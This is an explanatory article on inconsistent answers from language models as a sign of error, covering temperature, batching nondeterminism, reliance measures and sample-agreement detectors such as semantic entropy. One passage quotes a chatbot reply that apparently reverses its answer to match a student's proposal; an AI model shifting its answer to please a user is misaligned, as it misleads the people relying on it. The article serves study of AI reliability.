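# Inconsistent answers from language models as a sign of unreliability, and how users respond to them

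## Sampled answers, reliance and cues

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by continuing the text it receives; chatbots such as ChatGPT use one to answer questions. Wrong answers from these models often read as fluently as right ones, so a user who does not already know the answer needs some other sign of error. One possible sign is inconsistency, which occurs when a model makes statements that cannot all be true. For an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, and prompted it to argue for the wrong answer so that they could show the reply to participants. The reply began with "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put Brazil's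 share at about half.

Two thirds of 430 million is about 287 million, and 213 million is just under half of 430 million, so the figures contradict the "yes". Any two of the three statements could be true together, so a reader can find the conflict only by comparing all three and doing the division, which takes some effort but no outside source. The conflict shows that at least one statement is false, but logic alone can't show which (here it was the "yes"). A model can also contradict itself across answers, by answering the same question "yes" once and "no" another time. Much of that variation comes from the way a model's software picks each word.

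### How a model samples an answer

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The decoder, a procedure that selects tokens, then picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. When the decoder uses sampling, it picks at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers.

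A setting called temperature, written *T*, controls how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates. If candidate *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose that a multiple-choice question has the options A, B and C, that the model answers with a single letter, and that the three letters have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, and dividing each by the total gives the probabilities. At *T* = 0.5 the scores double to 4, 2 and 0 before the same calculation. Two independent runs agree if both give A, both give B or both give C, so the chance that they differ is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

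| | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| Option B | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| Option C | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| Two runs differ | | 48.9% | 23.5% |

Halving the temperature roughly halves the rate of disagreement. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent calculation that raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales them all to total one. Lowering *T* from 1 to 0.5 therefore squares every probability, which shrinks the small ones most.

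The formula does not depend on which option is true. If the right answer is C, a user who asks twice at *T* = 0.5 gets the wrong answer A both times in three cases out of four. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more consistent without changing the ranking of the options. How often a user sees the answers disagree therefore depends partly on a setting that does not change what the model has learned.

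As *T* approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token. The formula would divide by zero at *T* = 0, so software usually just takes the top token every time at that setting. In theory the output is then identical on every run, but in practice it often varies. Companies process many users' requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier tests at *T* = 0 in which accuracy on the same set of tasks moved by double-digit percentages from run to run. For sampling above zero, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these hardware effects barely affect probabilities close to 0 or 1 and matter most for those between 0.2 and 0.8. In the worked example, options A and B fall in that range at *T* = 1, and no option does at *T* = 0.5.

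Some products do not let users choose the temperature. GPT-5 did not when *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the same task on it three times, asking for test cases to match 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96 percent each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements, so a stable average can hide changes in individual answers.

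In longer answers, each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early "yes" affects everything after it. The prompt fixed the verdict in the Brazil reply, but a randomly sampled first word can also put a verdict in place before the model generates the supporting figures. Temperature also has a less predictable effect on whole texts than on a single choice. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) proves that raising it always increases the uncertainty of one choice among fixed options, and shows that this guarantee does not automatically extend to text generated token by token.

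Users who repeat a question also rarely give the model the same input. Within one chat, the earlier exchange becomes part of the new input. A product that searches the web or keeps a memory of past conversations may supply different material the second time. Hydari and Iqbal count such changes in input as a separate source of variation.

### Reliance, and two ways of getting it wrong

An inconsistency helps a user only if it changes what the user does with the answer. Reliance means adopting the model's answer as one's own. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats reliance as an action, separate from any feeling about the system. Overreliance is adopting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance requires adopting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

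Users can fail by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones, so a warning that makes them more suspicious in general can leave them worse off. For example, suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A user adopts 90 percent of its answers, then reads a warning about errors and adopts only 60 percent, but is no better at telling which answers are wrong. The table gives the counts before and after the warning.

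| | User adopts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right (70) | Appropriate reliance: 63 → 42 | Underreliance: 7 → 28 |
| Model is wrong (30) | Overreliance: 27 → 18 | Appropriate reliance: 3 → 12 |

The number of good decisions drops from 66 to 54, even though overreliance falls by a third. Someone who evaluated only the wrong answers would conclude that the change had helped. In general, if the model is right with probability *a* and the user adopts its answers at a rate *r* whether they are right or wrong, the share of good decisions is *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). Lowering *r* reduces that share whenever *a* is above one half. A useful cue would change the two rows by different amounts. For instance, a user might still adopt 63 of the right answers but reject 15 of the wrong ones, making 78 good decisions.

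Kim and colleagues set the accuracy of the answers they showed at 50 percent. By the same formula, indiscriminate suspicion has no effect on the total at that level. Readers need separate figures for right and wrong answers to distinguish such suspicion from better judgement.

Researchers, including Kim and colleagues, often measure reliance by whether the user's final answer agrees with the model's. This overstates the model's influence when the user would have given that answer anyway. Many researchers therefore ask for an answer both before and after the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. It lets researchers count how often people switch to the model's answer. For numerical estimates, they can also calculate the "weight of advice", which is how far the user moves toward the advice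 as a fraction of the initial gap. Someone who moves from 100 to 150 after advice of 200 has a weight of 0.5.

Switching can be right or wrong, so researchers score it against the correct answer, but their methods differ. For example, a user may start with a wrong answer, receive the same wrong answer from the model and keep it. The older method counts this as overreliance. A newer method, in use since 2023, excludes the case because there is no evidence that the advice had any effect. The definitions in the table above match the older method and suit experiments that collect only a final answer.

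Measures of agreement and switching suit questions with one correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they poorly capture how people use a language model's reply, because the reply has many parts and a user can adopt some while rejecting others. For example, someone might reject a model's "yes" to a question about Brazil but still copy the two population figures from the same reply into an essay.

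### From the presence of a cue to a decision

An unreliability cue is a feature that a user can observe and that indicates the answer is more likely to be wrong. An inconsistency can prevent overreliance only if it is present in what the user sees, it is a valid cue, and the user notices it and acts on it. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in its model of how people judge a system. It places the relevance and availability of cues on the system's side, and their detection and utilization on the human's. The paper uses "utilization" to mean how a person interprets a cue when forming an impression of the system. Here, cue use has the stricter meaning of how much the user's decision changes when the cue is present.

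Someone has to read the answers and count the disagreements to establish whether they are inconsistent. A user who asks once does not see a disagreement that would appear only on a second try.

Cue validity is how well a cue separates wrong answers from right ones. Measuring it requires an answer key but no users. If inconsistencies appeared in 30 percent of wrong answers and 30 percent of right ones, they would have no validity as a cue. Answers can also vary for reasons other than error. *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered questions about vehicles and deliveries, with each prompt sampled 25 times at a raised temperature. Examining the model's five most probable tokens gave comparable results. The probabilities peaked sharply at the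 correct length of a well-documented car, but were low and flat for the cargo space of a car that does not exist. When the question didn't specify whether the rear seats were up or down, two peaks often appeared, and each could be correct under one reading. Answers about delivery times varied because real delivery times vary. In these last two cases, a user would be wrong to take the differences as a sign of error.

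Experiments that record only final decisions make it hard to tell whether participants noticed an inconsistency. If participants adopt an inconsistent answer as readily as a consistent one, they may have missed the conflict, or they may have seen it and judged it unimportant. Highlighting the conflict on the screen would help only if they had missed it. Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the inconsistencies in their materials, since each reply ran to fewer than 180 words and needed no specialist knowledge, but they cautioned that a long or technical reply could hide one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations preserve what a user types next but reveal little of what the user privately believed or later decided.

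Even a highly valid cue can have a small effect, because losses at each step multiply. If one wrong answer in four contained an inconsistency, half of the readers noticed it, and half of those rejected the answer because of it, the cue would prevent overreliance on one wrong answer in sixteen.

### Why trust ratings cannot stand in for behaviour

Many studies ask participants to rate their trust in a system, usually on a numerical scale. Trust in this sense is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something under uncertainty, and it need not match what people do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation and found that the average correlation across people between trusting a system and depending on it was quite low.

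Circumstances can lead people to trust a system without relying on it, or to rely on it without trusting it. Schlicker and colleagues note that someone who trusts a system highly may still do a task alone when a mistake would have serious consequences, while time pressure can make people act as if they trust a system when they don't. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI systems more. The study, which used interviews and think-aloud sessions, attributes this to social barriers, as students rated the experts' knowledge highly but found the AI easier to turn to. This evidence is qualitative and doesn't measure how common the pattern is.

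Self-reported confidence, another frequent measure, can mislead in the same way because it can rise while reliance falls. When Kim and colleagues showed participants wrong answers without explanations, adding links to sources lowered agreement with the model from 78.2 to 68.2 percent but raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The scale measured participants' confidence in their own final answers, so someone who had checked a link and rejected the model's claim had good reason to feel surer.

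## Kinds of inconsistency, and why they are a recent cue

Under the definition used here, which Kim and colleagues take from a logic textbook, statements are inconsistent if they cannot all be true. Some wrong answers are consistent by this definition. Suppose a reply said that Brazil has 213 million people and South America has 300 million, so more than two thirds of the continent's people live in Brazil. The conclusion follows from the figures, so the reply is consistent, but the figure for South America is far too low.

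Kim and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in their materials by checking every pair of statements in each reply. One reply claimed that all mammals except the platypus bear live young, then named the echidna as another mammal that does not. Those two statements conflict without a third. In the reply about Brazil, checking pairs reveals the conflict only if the two population figures are treated as a single statement. Checking larger groups takes much more work, since ten statements make 45 pairs but 120 groups of three.

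### Where the conflict lies

A language model can contradict itself within one response, across repeated runs of the same prompt, across differently worded versions of a question, or after a user challenges its answer.

Someone who asks a question once can see only contradictions within that response. In June 2024, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. One reply stated that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo, but also that each city had hosted twice.

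Other conflicts appear only if the user asks the same question again in the same words. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, give the example of ChatGPT sometimes answering "Japan" and sometimes "Hong Kong" when asked which country has the highest life expectancy.

Two people who ask the same question in their own words may differ in more than their wording. The blog post *an ai odyssey part 2 prompting peril* (2026) describes two colleagues who wanted more accurate results from OpenAI's programming interface and wondered whether they could make the model do more reasoning. One asked ChatGPT and was told "no". The other asked essentially the same question and was told "yes", along with the name of the interface to use. The post lists the wording, the users' personal settings and their chat histories as possible causes, but the anecdote doesn't show which of these mattered. Controlled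 tests can change the wording alone. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models responded differently when an object in the question changed from singular to plural.

When a user challenges an answer, the input changes further, because the model receives both its earlier answer and the user's objection. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes a reply from a student's chat with ChatGPT that apologizes for an error and continues, "You are correct that the correct answers are b and c." The student had evidently already proposed b and c, so the new answer may simply follow the student's message.

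### Five ways in which two answers differ

Two answers to one question can differ a great deal without contradicting each other. In a preliminary study to classify such differences, Lee and colleagues drew 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a test set built around common misconceptions, with two from each of ten categories such as law, nutrition and weather. In September 2023 they put each question to ChatGPT 3.5 twice, following one answer with a paraphrase of the question and the other with "Is it a correct answer?" They compared the two initial answers with each other, and each initial answer with the response to its follow-up, which made three pairs per question and 60 in all. Five of the researchers marked the information that did not match and grouped the mismatches into types.

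| Type | What differs | Example from the 60 pairs | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main answer | The answer itself and all the supporting details | The large country that spent the most on international tourism was China / was the United States | No |
| Detail volume | One passage has more supporting details | Only one passage adds that raising a chimpanzee as a human child is ethically controversial | Yes |
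| Detail content | Same answer and same number of details, but different details | Coffee is a morning ritual in America / became a symbol of the American Revolution | Yes |
| Detail expansion | One passage develops a detail that both contain | Gluten-free products often lack certain nutrients / and may also contain added sugars and fats | Yes |
| Paraphrasing | Only the wording | Two versions of the point that a fast-paced lifestyle raises demand for coffee | Yes |

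Lee and colleagues call all five types inconsistencies, but only the pair about tourism is one under the definition used here. In the other four examples, a reader could accept both answers. The most frequent type was paraphrasing, which can't produce a contradiction if the meaning stays the same. A count of all five types would therefore consist largely of harmless variation. Lee and colleagues chose main-answer conflicts for their later experiment with readers because they expected these to affect people's view of the AI most.

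The types describe which part of the text changed, so they don't always show whether two answers contradict each other. Answers that differ in detail content can be contradictory, for instance if they agree on a verdict but give different years for the same event. Different main answers can also both be true. One sampled question asked for some cities that get more rainfall than Seattle. If one answer named Miami and another New Orleans, both would be right.

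Some contradictions fit none of the five types. Kim and colleagues prepared a right and a wrong reply to the question about Brazil. The replies have opposite verdicts but the same population figure for Brazil and nearly the same one for South America. Lee and colleagues define a main-answer inconsistency as one in which all the supporting details differ too, so this pair does not qualify.

The study can't show how often each type occurs in everyday use, because Lee and colleagues picked TruthfulQA for questions that were likely to produce wrong answers and so a wider range of inconsistencies. The study also used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old.

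### Hard cases

Rounded numbers can look like contradictions. The right reply about Brazil gives South America's population as about 440 million, and the wrong one gives it as about 430 million. Both figures can't be exact, but whether they conflict as estimates depends on how loosely one reads "about", which is a matter of judgement. If each is rounded to the nearest ten million, they are compatible only at the boundary of 435 million. The difference doesn't affect the answer to the question, because two thirds of the continent's population would be 287 million or 293 million, and Brazil has 213 million people in both replies. Researchers who count contradictions can handle such cases by setting a tolerance in advance.

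An ambiguous question can get two true answers that seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues asked whether Tesla debuted its first car model before or after the founding of Dropbox, and one participant saw ChatGPT date the debut to 2008 and later to 2006. Tesla unveiled the Roadster in 2006 and delivered the first cars in 2008. Both years are defensible, but they lead to opposite answers because Dropbox was founded in 2007. Kim and colleagues treat the change as an inconsistency, but it is one only if "debut" means the same thing in both answers. The life expectancy example may also depend on a definition, since Hong Kong is a territory of China and some lists of countries leave it out.

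Two different answers can both be correct if the facts changed between runs. When Kim and colleagues ran their sessions in June 2024, Paris and Tokyo had each hosted the Summer Olympics twice. Paris hosted for a third time that summer, so the correct answer to whether it had hosted more often than Tokyo was "no" in June and "yes" in September. Dating each answer removes the apparent conflict. Dates don't reconcile the two answers about tourism, because both began by giving September 2021 as the date of the model's latest knowledge.

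Questions of opinion may have no correct answer. Suppose a model recommends Lisbon over Porto for a weekend trip in one run and Porto over Lisbon in the next. These recommendations are compatible if the first is about museums and the second about food, but they conflict if both are about the trip as a whole, because the two cities can't each be better than the other overall. If the choice is purely one of taste, though, nobody can mark either answer wrong, so nobody can measure how well the conflict predicts error. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using only objective questions.

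Corrections raise a different difficulty, because the model has withdrawn one of the statements. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* quotes a reply that reads "I apologize for any confusion, but the correct answer is b) Mac", which followed a contradictory response. A speaker who takes back a claim no longer holds both, but the pair still fits the definition, since the model produced both statements and they can't both be true. Counting such pairs seems better for a cue of unreliability, because an apology doesn't guarantee that the second answer is right. Another reply in the same chats admits an error in a calculation and promises to recompute the probabilities. It contradicts the earlier figures only if it treats them as wrong or supplies new ones. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* groups such replies with answers that are simply wrong or off the point, so its category is much wider than inconsistency.

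### The argument that the cue is new

Kim and colleagues argue that the responses of language models contain new forms of unreliability cue, among them inconsistencies. They contrast these models with "classical" AI models, chiefly classifiers, which are programs that assign each case to one of a set of categories. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. A classifier returns the same output whenever it receives the same input.
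2. A classifier chooses from a fixed set of outputs.
3. A language model samples, so the same prompt can yield conflicting answers.
4. A language model writes open-ended text, and its training does not limit it to logically consistent statements, so one answer can contain a conflict.

Kim and colleagues mention fixed outputs mainly to explain why missing explanations and missing sources are new cues. Fixed outputs also matter for inconsistency, because a single label such as "spam" has no parts that could contradict each other. If all four premises hold, users of language models can encounter two kinds of inconsistency, within a response and between responses, that users of classifiers could not.

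Kim and colleagues cite *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) for the cues that users of classifiers did have. In the study, 26 people thought aloud during two tasks. One task was to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and occupation. The other was to identify a person's profession from a short biography. A classifier supplied a prediction, along with one of two kinds of explanation. Feature-based explanations showed how much each detail or word had contributed to the prediction. Example-based explanations showed two similar cases from the classifier's training data, with its prediction and the correct answer for each.

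Some participants distrusted the classifier when it gave a high weight to gender or made different predictions for examples of different genders. Some thought it failed to consider features in combination, such as how the importance of other details should change with a person's occupation. Others expected it to do badly on rare cases, such as a biography in an unusual format. Participants with machine learning experience made most of these general comments. Most participants, however, recognized from the examples that a prediction was unreliable when the classifier had been wrong about similar people. Only a few noticed a comparable warning in the feature weights, when the evidence pointed about equally in both directions.

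Participants also made better decisions when they saw example-based explanations. On the income task, they were right 61.1 percent of the time without AI, 60.6 percent with feature-based explanations and 71.1 percent with examples. On the biography task, the figures were 60.0, 64.4 and 71.2 percent. The classifier was right on 62.5 percent of the cases. Chen and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory and could not isolate how much of the gain came from recognizing unreliable predictions. Examples also left participants freer to form their own view first. The sample was small, and nearly three quarters of participants had graduate degrees.

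Different predictions for people of different genders are close to an inconsistency, but they do not meet the strict definition, because one person can earn more than $50,000 and a similar person less. They conflict only if the reader adds a premise, such as that the two people are alike in every respect that matters. Participants also needed an interface that displayed other cases to notice the difference, and a prediction with no explanation would not have shown them any.

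### How well the premises hold

A classifier gives the same output for the same input only while the classifier itself stays the same. If a company retrains its spam filter, a message that passed on Monday may fail on Tuesday. An unchanged system can also treat two versions of one question differently, because each wording is a different input. Lee and colleagues cite 2019 work by Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh that found inconsistencies in question-answering models three years before ChatGPT was released. So between-response inconsistency existed in earlier AI systems, at least for related questions. Chatbots made it much easier to encounter, since anyone can ask one the same question in several ways within a minute.

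A classifier that picks one label from a fixed set can't contradict itself within an answer, but one that scores each photo tag separately could mark a picture as both "indoor" and "outdoor". A fixed set also doesn't prevent conflicts between runs. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) put multiple-choice questions to small language models repeatedly, and the models could still change their answers, even though each answer was one letter from a short list. Conflicts in this format are easy to detect because a program only has to compare two letters, whereas someone has to work out whether two paragraphs of prose conflict.

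The premise about training is the hardest to dispute as a description of how conflicts within a response can arise, but it describes current practice, which developers can change. Lee and colleagues cite methods for reducing inconsistencies by combining several outputs or several models. If such methods became standard, users would see fewer conflicts.

Outside computing, inconsistency is a very old cue of unreliability. Lawyers cross-examining a witness look for differences between the testimony and an earlier statement, and patients notice when a doctor's advice changes between visits. Prabhudesai and colleagues point out that not every person or resource is completely reliable, and that people cope by comparing sources or asking for clarification. People have only recently been able to apply this habit to a computer program that answers in prose.

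A witness who is asked the same question twice remembers the first answer and can try to stay consistent with it. In a new chat with no stored memory, a language model receives no record of its earlier answer, so its second answer is closer to an independent attempt. Both answers can still share the same error because they come from the same model.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero turns off the sampling that makes a language model's answers vary between runs, but the output can still vary because of the way chips round numbers. Researchers have often assumed that this setting fixes the output, and Prabhudesai and colleagues ran most of their tests at zero so that each query would give a fixed response.

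Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Adding 1,230 and 4 first gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, so the errors are much smaller. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, demonstrates the effect with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

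Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of additions would change from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab found that the calculations a language model needs to produce a token don't usually depend on which of a chip's many processing cores finishes first. In a separate test, repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time. Both results count against the common account that cores finish in an unpredictable order and the additions follow that order. Hydari and Iqbal also call this account incomplete.

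The better-supported explanation is that servers process users' requests in batches of varying size. When the batch is large, each core can do all the additions for its own share of the requests. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each long sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals, which changes the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and got different results for the same row, although each calculation gave the same result every time it was repeated. The number of other requests varies and users can't see it, so the output appears random to them.

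*LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small differences spread through the model's layers and from one token to the next until they change the text. Batching may not be the only cause. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by developers of software that runs language models, also names a cache that stores earlier calculations for reuse.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that a rounding difference changes the output only when two tokens have almost the same score. Suppose option A on a multiple-choice question scores 2.0000 and option B scores 1.9999. If a different batch lowers A's score by 0.0002, the answer changes to B. If B had scored 1, the same difference would have had no effect. In a longer answer, the change may replace a word with a synonym, which creates no contradiction, or it may turn a "yes" into a "no".

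Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a post by a company that sells an AI code-editing tool, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, a figure it credits to Thinking Machines Lab. Outputs count as different if even one word changes, so the 80 may not include any contradictions. *Beyond Reproducibility* compared several models and found similar amounts of numerical variation in their token probabilities. It concludes that differences in test scores between models more likely come from their underlying probabilities or response lengths than from this variation.

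The same arithmetic could also affect many classifiers, which are neural networks that run in batches on the same kinds of chip. In principle, a borderline case could receive a different label when the server is busy. But a classifier makes only one choice per case, while a language model may make hundreds in a row, and one changed choice can alter all the later ones.

Language models don't have to vary either. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a developer can fix the random choices by starting the random-number generator from the same seed, and can fix the arithmetic by using software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS reports that, with deterministic software, two separate training runs of the model Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. This stability adds computing overhead, which Morph puts at about 34 percent. With both measures in place, an unchanged model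 would give the same answer, right or wrong, to every identical request, but rewording the question could still change the answer.

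## How well inconsistency indicates error

Repeated samples agree when one answer has most of the probability, and scatter when many answers share it. Suppose a user asks for the birth year of a famous physicist. The training text probably contained the year many times, so the model gives it nearly all the probability and every sample repeats it. For an obscure local official, the text may have contained no year at all. The model still generates one, and 1868, 1871 and 1874 may be about equally likely. According to *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), the key idea behind detecting errors by sampling is that an uncertain model tends to produce answers with different meanings, while a confident model's answers cluster around one meaning or a few.

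The official has only one birth year, so if the samples give three, at least two are wrong. Agreement doesn't show that an answer is right, because a model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it as consistently as a truth. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, suggests that many errors are learned falsehoods. Its developers researched 571 wrong answers from ten models and could classify 153. Of these, 66 percent gave an Australian rule that a newer one had replaced, 22 percent gave a rule from another country, and 12 percent gave a value that appears in no rule. The models could therefore have learned most of the classified errors from real documents, and only the invented values resemble the official's made-up birth year. However, the classification doesn't show how consistently the models repeated each kind of error, and nearly three quarters of the errors remain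 unclassified.

How often an error repeats also depends on the temperature. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, if A is wrong, ten samples will all give A about 2 percent of the time at *T* = 1 and about 24 percent of the time at *T* = 0.5. A count of consistent errors therefore means little without the temperature and the number of samples.

### Measuring agreement among samples

The simplest measure is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If six samples out of ten name Japan, agreement is 60 percent. In 2023 Wang and colleagues proposed using the most common answer as the model's final answer to raise accuracy, a method they called self-consistency. Ding (2026) recounts in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that developers have since used the level of agreement as a confidence score. For instance, a system might accept an answer with 90 percent agreement but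 send the question to a more expensive model if agreement is 40 percent.

Counting votes works when answers are single letters or numbers. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, extends the idea to longer text. It takes one reply, samples several more from the same prompt, and checks each sentence of the original against them. If a biography says that someone studied in Vienna while the other samples name Prague, Graz and Zurich, that sentence gets a high score for likely error, even if the rest of the biography is consistent across samples. The method needs only the replies' text, so it also works on commercial chatbots that don't provide token probabilities. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the method rests on the intuition that output based on knowledge is more self-consistent.

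Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. Calculated over exact wordings, it would treat "Japan" and "It's Japan" as different answers, so semantic entropy groups answers by meaning first. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Sample *K* answers to the same question.
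2. Use a language model trained to judge entailment, which means whether one text follows from another. Two answers go in the same cluster if each follows from the other.
3. Divide the number of answers in cluster *k* by *K* to get its share, *p<sub>k</sub>*.
4. Combine the shares of all *M* clusters:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \ln p_k$$

*H* is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and ln *K* if they all mean different things. *HalluScan* divides *H* by ln *K* to get a score between 0 and 1.

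Suppose a model answers ten times when asked which country has the highest life expectancy. Six answers name Japan in various wordings, three name Hong Kong and one names Monaco, so the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy terms, −p ln p for each share p, are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, which total about 0.90. Dividing by ln 10 (2.30) gives 0.39.

| Ten sampled answers | Majority agreement | Semantic entropy | Score from 0 to 1 |
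|---|---|---|---|
| All name Japan | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 Japan, 3 Hong Kong, 1 Monaco | 60% | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 6 Japan, 4 others that all differ | 60% | 1.23 | 0.53 |
| Ten different countries | 10% | 2.30 | 1 |

The two middle cases have the same majority, but entropy is higher when the remaining answers are more scattered. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so ten samples naming Japan would have zero entropy even if the correct answer were Monaco.

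Researchers vary these steps. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* groups answers whose numerical representations are similar enough, then adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group instead of counting them. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores individual claims by sorting 25 samples into those that support the claim, contradict it or do neither. With this method, a claim that all 25 samples contradict would get an entropy of zero, the same as one that all 25 support.

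All these methods take more computation than a single answer because they need extra samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a way to estimate semantic entropy that needs 41 percent fewer samples on average for the same performance. It also notes that semantic entropy targets confabulations, which are statements the model makes up. Models also make other kinds of errors, such as repeating an outdated rule that they have learned well.

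### Errors that repeat

Ding tested majority agreement using runs by 53 members of a graduate computer science course, who put questions to three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Ding counted a question as right if the majority answer was right. Agreement correlated positively but weakly with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompting method and test. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical ranking.

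The table gives the figures for GPQA. "With reasoning" means the prompt asked the model to work through the problem before answering. The last two columns are calculated from Ding's rounded figures, so they could be off by a few points.

| Model | Majority answer wrong, all questions | Wrong when at least 80% of samples agreed | Wrong when fewer agreed | Share of wrong answers with at least 80% agreement |
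|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 70% | 42% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 48% | 36% | 68% | 47% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, with reasoning | 42% | 28% | 62% | 39% |
| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 48% | 65% | 71% |

For all three models, answers with less agreement among samples were wrong more often. High agreement was much less informative for gpt-4.1, the largest of the three. Its answers were wrong 52 percent of the time overall and 48 percent of the time when at least 80 percent of the samples agreed. About seven in ten of its wrong answers had that much agreement, so a user who looked only for disagreement would have missed most of its errors. Still, in a small comparison on 50 GPQA questions, agreement tracked correctness about as well as the model's stated confidence, or slightly better.

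Rewording the question didn't remove these errors. Several course members usually ran each question, using prompts they wrote themselves, and on 28 percent of the GPQA questions, everyone who tested gpt-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, though, gpt-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order on only 56 percent of them, and gpt-4.1-mini on only 35 percent. Some of the agreement in the original runs therefore came from the order of the options. A user who repeats a multiple-choice question in exactly the same form can likewise see more agreement than they would if the options were shuffled.

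A few of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. The key to one GPQA question gives B as the answer, while gpt-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models all chose D. The GPT-4.1 family is also more than a year old. The Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, are newer, but Ding drew only ten samples from them on each of 48 questions. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with at least 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of the questions. It got 36 percent of those questions wrong, and they made up about 15 of its 20 wrong answers. Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20 percent of its high-agreement questions and was slightly more accurate overall than Opus 4.7.

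*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) repeatedly tested GPT-5.1 on 200 multiple-choice questions and let it use a scientific simulator. The model was right every time on 42 questions, wrong every time on 40, and right only some of the time on the other 118. It may not have chosen the same wrong option each time on those 40 questions, but if it did, about half of its completely consistent answers were wrong.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test for repeated errors. They called an error self-consistent if a model's answer at temperature zero and 15 more drawn at temperature 0.5 all meant the same thing. They then measured how well several methods separated errors from right answers, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. Across four open models and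 two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

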